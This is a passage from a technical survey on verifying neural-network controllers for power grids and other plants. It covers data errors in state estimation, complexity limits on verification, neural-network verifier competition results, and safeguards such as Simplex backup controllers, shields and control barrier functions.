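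Many different sets of weights make a large network behave identically, so engineers care about its behaviour in the states that the process visits, not about the exact weights. But the network can still be inaccurate in states that the process rarely visits. *Autonomous Neural Adaptive Control as a Self-Consistent Transfer Operator* (2026) gives a numerical example in which a learned compensator receives only weak random variation. The slowest part of the learning takes about 78,000 steps to make substantial progress. After 40,000 steps, the compensator is accurate near the target but still has large errors in rarely visited states, which in a power grid or a chemical plant would include most emergencies.

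One way around this is to store informative data and keep learning from them during quiet periods. *System Identification and Control Using Lyapunov-Based Deep Neural Networks without Persistent Excitation* (2025) takes this approach and proves that the error in a deep network's weights stays bounded and that the influence of the starting error decays exponentially. The proof requires a learning condition that gets stricter as the initial weight error grows, so the network has to start reasonably close to a good solution, and nobody can measure how close it is. The older theory for models that are linear in their parameters often needed no such condition. Other researchers build a stability requirement into the network's training.

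Tsakalis's theorem on bursts also assumes a model that is linear in its parameters, so it applies directly to a network in which only the last layer keeps learning, provided the estimator meets the theorem's other conditions. The proof does not hold as written for a network that adjusts all its layers. However, quiet data still don't distinguish good weights from bad ones in such a network, and there is no obvious reason to expect bursts to be rarer.

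Freezing the network prevents drift and bursting, because both require parameters to change. But a model identified under one controller is still valid only for a limited range of other controllers, a problem Anderson included in his 2005 list. Lippi analyses this problem for neural networks. Engineers usually have to collect training data with a conventional controller running, because an unstable process would otherwise run away. Disturbances then affect both the process and the controller's actions, so the network partly learns the disturbances. Once in service, the network's own actions move the process into states that differ from those in the training data.

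In an example from the *Self-Consistent Transfer Operator* paper, a cautious baseline controller, $-0.80x$, runs the process while the compensator trains, and a gentler one, $-0.25x$, replaces it for deployment. This changes the compensator's correct output from $d(x) - 0.55x$ to $d(x)$, where $d(x)$ is the unknown force it has to cancel. Even a compensator that had learned its training task perfectly would be wrong by $0.55x$ from the first step of deployment, and the error would grow as the process moved further from its target.

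## Theory: why live data and generated plans are hard to verify

The loops that Anderson and Rohrs analysed have one output and two adjustable settings, so a page or two of algebra is enough to find out when they fail. A national grid has thousands of sensors, and a planner may respond to them with a sequence of actions that nobody wrote down beforehand. Verifying such a system means showing, by proof or by test, that it meets its stated requirements, and engineers have to do this before they know what data will arrive or what plans the planner will generate.

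### Too much data to inspect

If a grid has 1,000 synchronised sensors, each reporting 20 quantities 60 times a second, they produce 1.2 million values a second, or about 100 billion a day. If one value in a million is wrong, the loop receives a wrong value roughly every second. Nobody can inspect data at that rate, so software has to decide which values to use, and engineers have to verify that software too.

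Some values arrive late or not at all. A new sample is due every 17 milliseconds, so a message delayed by 50 milliseconds is three samples old. The software can wait for it, which adds delay to the loop and lowers the maximum gain at which the loop is stable, or it can go ahead with incomplete data. When a value never arrives, the software often repeats the last one received, but while the grid is steady, a frozen reading looks almost the same as a healthy one.

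A value can also be wrong because its time stamp is wrong. Synchronised sensors measure the angle of the voltage wave, which goes through 360 degrees in a sixtieth of a second. A clock error of one millisecond therefore shifts the angle by 21.6 degrees, even when the sensor measures the size of the voltage correctly.

### How state estimation catches bad data

State estimation uses the physics of the grid to catch such errors. Suppose one line brings power into a substation and two lines carry it away. Ignoring losses, inflow must equal outflow. Readings of 100 MW in and 60 MW and 40 MW out are consistent. If the last meter reads 50 MW instead, outflow exceeds inflow by 10 MW, so at least one meter is wrong. If a second meter at the far end of that line reads 40 MW, the 50 MW reading is the wrong one.

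A real estimator does this with thousands of equations. It finds the state of the grid that best fits all the readings, calculates what each meter should have read in that state, and subtracts this from the actual reading to get the residual. It then discards readings whose residuals are much larger than ordinary meter noise and repeats the fit.

The method depends on redundancy. If no other reading constrains what a meter measures, the best fit reproduces that meter's reading exactly, and the residual is zero however wrong the meter is. Several wrong readings can also agree with each other. In the substation, readings of 110 MW in and 70 and 40 MW out balance.

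In *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) proved that, under the standard linear approximation of the grid equations, errors leave every residual unchanged if they match the effect of a different but physically possible state. To introduce such errors deliberately, an attacker would need to know the network model and control enough of the meters. They simulated these attacks on test networks of up to 300 nodes.

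Independent faults rarely combine in this way, but faults with a common cause can. A bad clock at one substation may shift every angle measured there by the same amount, which looks like a real change in power flow unless other measurements contradict it. This complicates verification, because a proof about a planner usually assumes that the state estimate is accurate to within some margin. The residual test is the obvious way to check that assumption during operation, but it can pass even when the error exceeds the margin.

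### Counting failures and plans

Even with perfect data, there would be too many situations to examine one by one. A grid with 10,000 lines, transformers and generators has 10,000 possible single failures, about 50 million pairs and about 167 billion triples. If simulating one case takes a tenth of a second, a single processor needs 17 minutes for the single failures, 58 days for the pairs and more than 500 years for the triples.

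A thousand processors would simulate all the pairs of failures in under an hour and a half, and engineers can skip many pairs because the two pieces of equipment are too far apart to affect each other. But these counts are for one pattern of demand, one set of running generators and one response to each failure. Governors and AGC follow fixed rules, so each case has only one response to simulate. By contrast, a planner that can choose any of 50 switching actions at each of 10 steps has about $10^{17}$ possible plans for every case.

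Checking one finished plan is much easier. Software can simulate it step by step and test what would happen if any single element failed after each step. A 20-step plan has 200,000 such cases, which would take the thousand processors about 20 seconds. The check is only as good as the state estimate it starts from. It is much harder to show that the planner will always find an acceptable plan in time, including in situations that nobody has simulated. NASA's engineers faced this problem when they tested Remote Agent, which planned for a spacecraft in 1999.

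### What the complexity results rule out

A proof can cover infinitely many cases at once, so a large number of cases doesn't make verification impossible. Theorists have also found limits on proofs, each for a precisely defined class of problems.

A hybrid automaton is a model that combines modes, such as a heater being on or off, with quantities that change continuously in each mode, such as temperature. The basic safety question, called reachability, is whether the system can ever get from its starting conditions to a bad state. Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1995) proved in *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* that this question is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every hybrid automaton. They also showed that an algorithm exists if every quantity changes at a rate between fixed bounds within each mode and is reset whenever a change of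 mode alters those bounds.

The temperature of a room isn't reset when the heater comes on, so even a household thermostat fails these conditions. Engineers can still analyse a thermostat easily. The theorem only rules out a method that works for every system. Its proof uses automata that run for unlimited time and store a computer's memory in the exact values of continuous quantities, which a little noise would corrupt.

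For a particular plant over a limited time, software can often compute a set that is guaranteed to contain every reachable state. If the set contains no bad states, the plant is safe for that time. If it does contain some, we don't know whether the plant is safe, because the set may also include states the plant can't reach.

Planning has a different limit, which is computing time. STRIPS, the notation developed for Shakey's planner, describes the world as a list of facts that are true or false. Each action requires certain facts and changes others. *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) proved that deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete when the list of facts is finite and the actions contain no variables. An algorithm can always decide such problems using memory that grows only polynomially with their size, but all known algorithms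 take exponential time in the worst case. A hundred breakers, each open or closed, have about $10^{30}$ possible combinations.

Planning is still hard when actions are simple, since Bylander's result holds even if each action has at most two preconditions and two effects. Planning becomes easy if actions only make facts true and never require a fact to be false, but that restriction is impractical for breakers, which must be able to open again after they close.

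*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves that verifying a neural network built from ReLU units is NP-complete if the requirement consists of linear limits on the network's inputs and outputs. A ReLU unit passes on a positive input unchanged and outputs zero for a negative one. Running the network on a proposed counterexample is a quick way to check it, but finding a counterexample, or showing that none exists, may take exponential time.

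Verifying a neural network can be as hard as solving a logic puzzle. In one set of test problems from VNN-COMP, an annual competition for network verifiers, Edoardo Manino translated logic puzzles into ReLU networks, so that an output can reach 1 only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and no known method does. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) nevertheless report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that three tools gave the right answer for all 100 of Manino's networks, which encode puzzles with up to 100 variables. This is consistent with the worst-case results, which don't tell us how hard a typical problem is.

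### Checking a network alone

The leading verifiers compute bounds and then split the problem into cases. Suppose a network takes an input $x$ between −1 and 1 and outputs $\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$, and the requirement is that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each unit can output anything from 0 to 1, so adding the bounds gives an upper limit of 2, which isn't low enough. The two units are never positive together, but bounding them separately loses that information. If the verifier splits the input range at zero, one unit is always zero in each half. The upper limit is then 1 in both halves, which completes the proof. But each further level of splitting can double the work.

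The winner in 2025 was α,β-CROWN, which uses this approach. These are some of its results, where "solved" includes both proofs and counterexamples:

| Network | Parameters | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Image classifiers (small transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 125 of 200 |
| Grid dispatch | 4,000–680,000 | 63 of 69 |
| Image classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 175 of 200 |
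| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

When researchers first worked on the aircraft problems, individual proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2025, three tools solved every problem within a limit of about two minutes per problem.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The transformers have less than a thousandth as many as VGG-16 but were far harder to verify, partly because the designers of the transformer problems removed those with quick proofs or easily found counterexamples. Difficulty also depends on the range of inputs considered. Some of the VGG-16 problems allow only a single pixel to change, so a proof covers very little of what the network might encounter.

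The grid problems are the closest to infrastructure control. A network predicts the solution to AC optimal power flow, a detailed version of economic dispatch, from the demand at each point on the grid. The verifier has to bound how far the prediction can violate power balance and the line, generator and voltage limits as demand varies around a pattern with a known workable solution. The designers say these variations don't exactly match physical laws, and they tuned the problems so that a simple search wouldn't find counterexamples. The score of 63 out of 69 is therefore good evidence about the verifier, but weak evidence about how often a learned dispatcher would meet its limits in service.

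*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes the latest round, held in July 2026. The round had 3,618 problems, again on networks of up to 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN won again. Vibecheck came second. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

The best verifier still fails fairly often on large networks, even when their designers plan for verification. For a new set of problems, Konstantin Kaulen used image classifiers trained to make proofs about them possible. He ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 60,000 requirements, with up to 1,000 seconds for each, and it ran out of time on 2,994, or about 5%. For one network the rate was 14%. This kind of training also seems to reduce accuracy. On the harder of two settings for a standard set of small images, the classifiers were right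 less than 58% of the time.

Verifiers can have bugs, like any program. In a 2025 competition, one set of problems had 50 requirements, all false, with well-hidden counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came second overall, wrongly reported that it had proved 12 of them, and CORA wrongly reported that it had proved 18. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, although its developers had designed the set.

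Rounding is another source of error. Many proofs treat numbers as exact, while processors round them. Kaulen and colleagues found that the same input could violate a requirement on one machine and satisfy it on another. The 2026 organisers therefore specified the software and hardware on which they check counterexamples. This makes the verdicts reproducible, but a proof that assumes exact arithmetic may still not hold on the computer that would run the controller.

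### Checking a network inside a loop

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes verifying a network alone from verifying one that acts as a feedback controller, where the requirement concerns the state of the process it controls. The second is harder because the controller runs repeatedly, and each step starts from the result of the previous one.

Suppose a controller subtracts half the current error at every step. An error between −1 and 1 then halves each time. A crude verifier bounds the correction separately, between −0.5 and 0.5. Subtracting that range from the range of errors allows for an error of 1 with a correction of −0.5, which gives a new error of 1.5. This can't happen, because an error of 1 always produces a correction of +0.5, but the separate bounds don't record how the correction depends on the error. The verifier's range therefore grows by half at every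 step. After ten steps it is about ±58, while the true error is within ±0.001.

Better tools keep a formula that links the correction to the error, plus a small margin for what the formula leaves out. These margins still add up from step to step. If the loop shrinks them faster than each step adds new ones, the computed range stays small. Otherwise, the range grows until it includes bad states, even though the real loop may never go near them.

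Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compare four tools on 12 loops with neural network controllers. No controller has more than 1,000 neurons, 5 hidden layers or 12 inputs. Four of the loops show the range of difficulty:

| Loop | Time covered | Control steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeping its distance | 5 s | 50 | All four tools proved it safe, in 0.1–3 s |
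| Quadrotor reaching a set height | 5 s | 50 | One proof in 33 s, one in 58 min, one failure |
| Cart balancing a pole | 10 s | 500 | One proof, for a reduced range of starting states |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 s | 40 | No proof |

CROWN-Reach, an extension of α,β-CROWN to loops, produced the 58-minute quadrotor proof by dividing the starting states into 1,024 groups and analysing each one. JuliaReach failed on the full problem but succeeded when the range of starting positions and speeds was a hundred times narrower in each direction. For the cart, CORA needed the range cut to 40% in each of four dimensions, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the frequent control steps make the cart so difficult.

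They attribute the failure on the docking problem to its nonlinear speed limit, which depends on the distance between the two craft. CORA's developers also report that their computed set "explodes over time" while simulated flights look stable. The small safety margin may connect these explanations. The fastest permitted start has a speed of 0.396, and the limit at the closest starting distance is 0.403. With a margin below 2%, a small error in the computed set is enough to make the proof fail. JuliaReach did prove safety when the starting speeds were halved, which leaves a much wider margin.

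Small changes in how a tool models the loop can reverse the result. In a problem with a single pendulum, three tools proved that a controller that updates its output every 0.05 seconds meets its requirement. The fourth, immrax, modeled the controller as responding continuously and found a violation. Both answers are correct because the two loops have different timing, so a proof for one can't be relied on for the other.

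How engineers train a controller affects how easily they can verify it. Two controllers steer the same simulated robot around an obstacle, the first trained by ordinary reinforcement learning and the second on whole sets of states at once. The verification tool CORA needed 412 seconds to verify the first and about 2 seconds to verify the second.

All these proofs cover less than a minute of operation, while a grid runs for years. Engineers can keep errors from accumulating by proving a property of a single step that holds however often the step repeats. They can do this with a Lyapunov function, the energy-like quantity from adaptive control. If its value falls at every step from every state in a region around the target, and no step leaves the region, the process approaches the target however long the loop runs. Engineers then need to verify only one pass through a network, which VNN-COMP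 tools can handle.

The 2025 competition included 80 problems of this type for a quadrotor, and α,β-CROWN solved them all. The combined network had only 275 parameters and six inputs. In it, a second neural network replaced the quadrotor's equations of motion, so the proofs apply to that approximation and not directly to an aircraft.

### Verification during operation

Engineers can leave part of the verification until the system is running. By then the software has an estimate of the current state and has to check only the options available now, instead of every option in every possible state. But the proof has to finish before the action is due, which for AGC would mean within six seconds. The two successful quadrotor proofs took at least six times as long as the flight they covered.

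ActivFORMS, the method from Weyns and Iftikhar, divides the work between the two periods. It has four stages:

1. Before deployment, engineers model the monitor, analyse, plan and execute functions as timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. They use a model checker, a program that explores a model's possible behaviours, to prove properties such as "if the planner has made a plan, the executor eventually carries it out".
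2. They deploy the models themselves. An engine runs them directly, so no programmer has to translate them into code and perhaps introduce errors. The proofs carry over if the engine works correctly.
3. During operation, the loop updates a second set of models with fresh measurements, such as the interference on a wireless network. It uses them to estimate how well each available configuration would meet the goals, and picks one that does.
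4. Operators can change the goals and replace the models while the system runs.

Exhaustive checking would often be too slow for the third stage, because the number of states grows so quickly with the size of the model. ActivFORMS uses statistical model checking instead. It simulates each option many times and counts how often the requirement holds. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, the estimated probability is within $\varepsilon$ of the model's true value with confidence $1-\alpha$ if the number of independent simulations is at least

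$$N = \frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For an accuracy of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, this gives 738 simulations, and for 1 percentage point it gives 18,445. More refined methods may need fewer, but halving the error generally takes four times as many simulations. With 100 options and a millisecond per simulation, one processor would take 74 seconds for 5-point accuracy and about half an hour for 1-point accuracy.

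The main attraction of the approach is that the number of simulations it needs doesn't depend on the number of states in the model. It works well for questions like whether a network will lose more than 10% of its messages, but is much less suited to rare disasters. To show with 95% confidence that a failure has a probability below one in a million, the software must run about three million simulations without a failure.

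Weyns and Iftikhar applied ActivFORMS to a network of security sensors in a university building in Leuven. They stress that its choices are only as good as the models it uses while running, and they assume that engineers know or can determine the probability distributions of the uncertain quantities. Months of measurements can provide these distributions for interference on a wireless network, but there may be very little data on the failures that threaten a grid.

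A related method, ENTRUST, also records why the result should be trusted. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) builds the method around the assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. In the paper's simple example, the claim that a heating system's software is safe rests on the claims that its control function is safe, that its monitoring function is safe, and that the two are independent. The evidence comes from simulation, testing and formal proof. Safety regulators in several industries already require assurance cases, but a fixed document can't describe a system that reconfigures itself.

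Before deployment, engineers using ENTRUST model and verify the controller, then write an assurance case with gaps for the evidence that depends on the configuration. When the system starts, and again after each significant change, software analyses the possible configurations, selects one and adds the results to the case, all without human involvement. People can review the argument's structure in advance, but they can't review the new evidence before the system acts on it.

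One of the test systems is an unmanned underwater vehicle that measures ocean properties. It has to take at least 20 sufficiently accurate measurements for every 10 metres it travels, while its sensors use no more than 120 joules. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one sensor takes 5 measurements a second, 90% of them accurate enough, and the vehicle moves at 2 metres a second. That gives 22.5 good measurements per 10 metres. If the sensor slows to 4 measurements a second with the same accuracy, the figure drops to 18. The vehicle can then slow to 1.8 metres a second to raise the figure to 20, or switch on another sensor and use more energy. Among the configurations that meet both limits, the software picks the one with the best trade-off between energy and speed.

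The software has two seconds to find such a configuration after a sensor's rate changes. If it fails, the vehicle must stop. Similarly, the second test system, which trades currency, skips the trade if it misses its deadline. Both rules make a missed deadline harmless, because doing nothing is safe for a while. A grid has no equivalent of stopping, so its control loop needs either a fallback controller that keeps the process running or a safety filter that can check each action quickly enough.

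Calinescu and colleagues assume that the vehicle, its low-level speed control and the stated requirements are correct. ENTRUST therefore verifies a supervisory layer on top of equipment that engineers have to verify by other means. This division of work is sensible, but it leaves out the interaction between a changing supervisor and the fast loops beneath it, which can itself cause instability.

Online learning makes verification during operation harder still, because a proof about a network applies to one set of weights and every update produces a network without a proof. A partial remedy is to verify a whole range of weights at once, and the VNN-COMP tool NNV can analyse networks whose weights vary in this way. If projection keeps the weights within that range during learning, the proof could in principle cover every network the learning might produce. But a wider range gives looser bounds,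 and the range a component needs to follow a changing process may be too wide for the proof to succeed.

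## What backup controllers and safety filters can guarantee

Engineers can leave the learned component unverified and prove a property of a simpler component next to it, instead of proving every new set of weights safe. If the proof holds whatever the learned component does, it still holds after every update.

A Simplex architecture has a trusted controller that takes over while the process is still recoverable. A shield permits only the actions that a formal model marks as safe, and a control barrier function limits how fast the process may approach a boundary. Training under a stability constraint instead builds the guarantee into the network, and the proof covers only the weights that training produced. Simple external safeguards are already in use, such as the fallback controller in a heating trial in Darmstadt and Google's checks on the actions of a learned cooling controller.

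### The Simplex architecture

Simplex began as a way to upgrade feedback control and radar systems safely while they were running, and factories have the same need. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) describe a plant that never adopted an improvement its researchers had demonstrated on a pilot plant, because the last change to the control code had shut the process down and the technician who wrote the code had left. They proposed running new software alongside a trusted controller that takes over if the new software misbehaves. At demonstrations, they invited the audience to insert bugs into the program balancing an inverted pendulum.

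Lui Sha made the general case in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Sha's 2008 paper, *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with sorting. Suppose a fast sorting program is too complicated to verify, but a slow one is simple enough. The fast program may rearrange the list but can't add, delete or alter items, and a short verified routine checks that its output is in order. If the output is out of order or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The final result is always correct, even if the fast program is faulty.

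A control command is harder to check than a sorted list because the correct command is often unknown. Under Sha's rule, the software allows a command, even a poor one, if the trusted controller could still recover the process from the resulting state.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the recoverable states as those from which the trusted controller can keep the process within its limits indefinitely. A common switching rule shrinks this set by a margin equal to the process's maximum rate of change multiplied by the time between checks.

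Suppose a tank must not fill above 10 metres, and its pump raises the level by up to 1 metre a minute. The fallback controller closes the inlet valve steadily over one minute, during which the level can rise another 0.5 metres, so any level up to 9.5 metres is recoverable. If the software checks every 30 seconds, the level can rise 0.5 metres between checks. The handover therefore has to happen at 9 metres, which leaves the top metre of the tank unavailable for normal operation. Checking every three seconds would raise the handover level to 9.45 metres.

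The guarantee holds whatever the learned controller does, as long as the rest of the system works as assumed. Sha says engineers must verify that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple component, that the simple component runs on time, and that it works correctly despite every fault the designers have allowed for. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If both controllers share a computer, an operating system crash may stop both.

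Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, ran a neural network and a backup controller in isolated sections of one chip. The controllers balanced a real Furuta pendulum, a rod held upright on the end of a motorised arm. The network, which has 769 parameters, normally does the balancing, and the backup is a simple linear controller. The researchers estimated the region from which the backup can recover as an ellipsoid. Every 2 milliseconds, software computes an index that is 0 at equilibrium and 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid. The backup takes over if the index passes 1 or the network's output is late. In one trial, the researchers pushed the pendulum hard and the network drove it towards instability. The backup took over and steadied it, and then the network resumed control.

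A strict guarantee would also require the software to predict the next state, since one bad command could carry the pendulum out of the recoverable region before the next check. Nesti and colleagues skipped this step to save computing time. Their ellipsoid was much smaller than the true region, and the problem never occurred in their tests. Over 10,000 samples, the round trip through the network took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds, so the slowest nearly filled the control loop's 4-millisecond period. They don't compare the pendulum's performance with and without the safeguard, so we can't tell how much the safeguard reduced it.

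When engineers cannot compute the recoverable region accurately and use a cautious estimate, the backup generally takes over more often than necessary. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) enlarge the region by using several backup controllers and working out, as a mobile robot drives, which of them could recover it.

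*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) drops the requirement to verify the backup in advance. Instead, software checks during operation that the backup's proposed commands are safe, so the backup can itself be a neural network. The paper proves that the architecture is safe and applies it to simulated groups of F-16 aircraft, whose controllers occasionally issue unsafe commands. As with all verification during operation, the difficulty is finishing the checks in time.

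### Shielding

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) also uses a water tank as an example, this one holding 100 litres. An open inlet valve adds 1 to 2 litres a second, and customers draw 0 to 1 litres a second. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds. The level must stay above 0 and below 100 litres.

The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres because the valve, once opened, has to stay open for three seconds and could add 6 litres. Opening it at 94 litres could therefore bring the level to 100, which a simple check that the tank isn't full would not prevent. Similarly, closing it at 3 litres could let the tank run dry.

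Software finds these rules by treating control as a game. An imaginary opponent chooses everything the controller can't, such as how much water customers draw, within the limits of a formal model. The software finds every state from which the controller can avoid a violation forever, whatever the opponent does. It then permits only actions that always lead to another such state. The tank game has 602 states, and the software built the shield in less than a second.

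Alshiekh and colleagues prove two properties of their shield. First, the requirements always hold if the real process behaves as the model allows. Second, the shield blocks an action only if some process consistent with the model could then violate a requirement.

If the process does something the model rules out, the construction counts the game as won, because the shield only has to work in environments that match the model. From then on, the shield permits every action. A gain of 3 litres in one second would therefore turn off the tank's protection, just when operators had learned that the inlet could deliver more water than the designers assumed. The paper calls the need for a model the main downside of its approach. In practice, engineers would want any departure from the model to raise an alarm and start a fallback controller.

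One remedy is to use a range of models. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses data to estimate a range for the probability of each outcome, then builds a shield that keeps the risk below a set threshold for the worst probabilities in that range. The guarantee still allows some risk, and there is a small chance that the true probabilities lie outside the range.

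In the 2017 experiments, which were all simulations, shielded learners performed at least as well as unshielded ones and usually learned faster. A simulated car never crashed with a shield, but without one it was still crashing at the end of training. These results come from small problems with accurate models, so they are probably close to the best case.

The shield has to stay in place after training. When it replaces an unsafe action with a safe one, the learner may receive the reward for the safe action and keep choosing the unsafe one. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a controller trained behind a safety filter, without any information about the filter, can eventually perform as well as one trained explicitly to meet the safety limits. Both controllers obey the same limits, so the guarantee doesn't cover performance lost to an overcautious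 filter.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function acts gradually instead of blocking or permitting whole actions. Engineers choose a function $h$ of the state that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its boundary. In its simplest form, the filter then requires

$$\dot h \;\geq\; -\alpha h$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. In the tank with a 10-metre limit, $h$ is the remaining margin, $10 - L$, where $L$ is the level. With $\alpha = 0.5$ per minute, the rule becomes

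$$\dot L \;\leq\; 0.5\,(10 - L)$$

At 9 metres, the filter allows the level to rise by up to 0.5 metres a minute, and at 9.8 metres by up to 0.1. If the learned controller commands a rise of 0.3 metres a minute at 9 metres, the filter passes the command unchanged. If it commands 0.8, the filter reduces this to 0.5, the closest permitted value. Even if the controller always commands the maximum, the level approaches 10 metres without reaching it. Starting from 9 metres, the margin shrinks to 37 centimetres after two minutes and to less than a centimetre after ten.

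*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) proves this in general for processes in which the command enters the equations linearly. If some available command always satisfies the condition, any sufficiently smooth controller that obeys it keeps the process in the safe region. If noise or a modelling error pushes the process out, the rule requires it to move back towards that region. At 10.2 metres, for example, the margin is −0.2, so the filter requires the level to fall by at least 0.1 metres a minute.

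The constant $\alpha$ works much like a gain. Suppose the same pump fills the tank from 5 to 9.9 metres as fast as the filter allows, which would take 4.9 minutes with no filter. The right-hand column shows how old the readings can be before the tank overflows:

| $\alpha$ (per minute) | Time to fill | Longest safe delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 15.8 min | 88 s |
| 0.5 | 9.0 min | 44 s |
| 1 | 6.3 min | 22 s |
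| 2 | 5.3 min | 11 s |

A filter with a large $\alpha$ reduces performance only slightly but needs fresh readings. The limit in the table comes from replacing the current margin with an old one, so that the margin $m$ obeys $\dot m(t) = -\alpha\, m(t-\tau)$, where $\tau$ is the delay. This is the continuous-time form of the delayed feedback loop from the theory of stability. The margin stays positive if $\alpha\tau$ is at most $1/e$, or about 0.37. Above this value the margin falls below zero, although the loop remains stable until $\alpha\tau$ reaches about 1.57.

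### Late and wrong readings

Suppose the reading is a minute old and shows 9 metres, but a storm has since filled the tank to 10. The filter's calculations are correct, but they use the old reading, so it still permits a rise of 0.5 metres a minute and the tank overflows.

The tank can overflow even without a storm. If the level has been steady at 9 metres and the learned controller starts commanding the maximum the filter allows, a one-minute delay makes the level peak about 4 centimetres above the limit after almost four minutes.

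The usual remedy for delayed measurements is to predict the current state. If the last reading was 9 metres and the pump has added 0.4 metres since, the filter should use 9.4 metres and permit a rise of 0.3 metres a minute. *Safety-Critical Control of Compartmental Epidemiological Models with Measurement Delays* (2020) applies this method to epidemics and shows that the guarantee weakens as the prediction error grows.

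Delays also occur between a command and its effect. In *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay*, Kiss, Daş and colleagues (2026) evaluate the safety condition at the state they predict the process will be in when a new command takes effect, because earlier commands will keep affecting the process until then. They add a margin for prediction errors. This margin is largest near the safety boundary and shrinks further inside, so it has little effect on performance when the process is far from its limits.

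A margin can also cover inaccurate sensors. If the gauge reads 0.3 metres low, the filter lets the true level approach 10.3 metres. Subtracting 0.3 from the margin prevents this, but leaves 0.3 metres of the tank unused whenever the gauge is accurate. *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and colleagues, 2021) generalises this approach and tests it on a Segway that estimates its state with a stereo camera. The method in *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) keeps the process in the original safe region when errors are small, and in a somewhat bigger region when they are larger.

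All these methods need a bound on the error. In the storm example the error is a metre, so a margin of 0.3 metres wouldn't have prevented the overflow. The bound is hard to establish for a grid's state estimate, since the residual test can miss faults with a common cause. Simplex and shielding have the same weakness because their checks also start from the estimated state, so a faulty sensor shared by the learned controller and its safeguard can make both fail.

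### Training under a stability constraint

An external filter still lets the learned controller issue bad commands and then corrects them. The alternative is to restrict training to controllers with a proof of stability. *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (Kamal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a small grid with two diesel generators and three wind turbines. When demand jumps, the turbines can briefly supply extra power by slowing their rotors, and a neural network sets how much.

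The researchers first used a simplified linear model of the grid to calculate near-optimal responses to many disturbances. These calculations were too slow to do in real time, so they trained the network to imitate the responses. They found that good imitation doesn't ensure stability. A simple linear controller trained without a stability constraint kept the first dip in frequency within the limit, but the frequency then swung more and more widely. When the controller was trained with a constraint, the frequency settled.

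For the neural network, the constraint is a Lyapunov function that must fall at every step:

$$V(x) = x^{\top}Px, \qquad V(x(k+1)) < V(x(k))$$

The state $x$ describes deviations in generator speed, mechanical power, governor valve position and turbine speed. A network's activation functions are nonlinear, so the proof replaces each one with upper and lower bounds on its output. This turns the stability requirement into a matrix inequality that standard software can solve. Training alternates between adjusting the weights to imitate the examples and finding a matrix $P$ that proves stability, until the results of the two steps agree.

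One such network was tested on a detailed simulation of the grid, with sudden power imbalances of 0.65, 0.70 and 0.75 megawatts. The frequency was supposed to stay above 59.5 hertz. With the largest imbalance, it fell to about 59.35 hertz without the network, but only to about 59.5 with it. A second network at another generator also worked, without any communication between the two.

The proof shows that the simplified model settles after a disturbance, but not that the frequency stays above 59.5 hertz on the way. Some runs on the simplified model dipped slightly below that limit, which Kamal and colleagues attribute to imperfect imitation. The detailed simulation also includes nonlinear equipment and a rule that sets very small network outputs to zero, and the proof covers neither. The evidence that the frequency stays above 59.5 hertz therefore comes from simulation and covers only a narrow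 range of disturbances.

The paper doesn't report results for the same network trained without the constraint, so readers can't calculate from this experiment how much the constraint reduces performance. It probably does reduce it, because the training objective explicitly trades imitation accuracy against how conservative the stability condition is.

### Wrong models, weak actuators and repeated switching

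A backup controller and its recoverable region normally come from a fixed model, which goes out of date as the process changes. Suppose wear makes the tank's inlet valve take two minutes to close instead of one. The level may pass the 9-metre handover threshold and reach 9.5 metres before the next check, then rise another metre while the valve closes, to 10.5 metres. The learned controller may have adapted to the slower valve even though nobody has updated the backup. Engineers have to retest the backup regularly, even if it never takes over.

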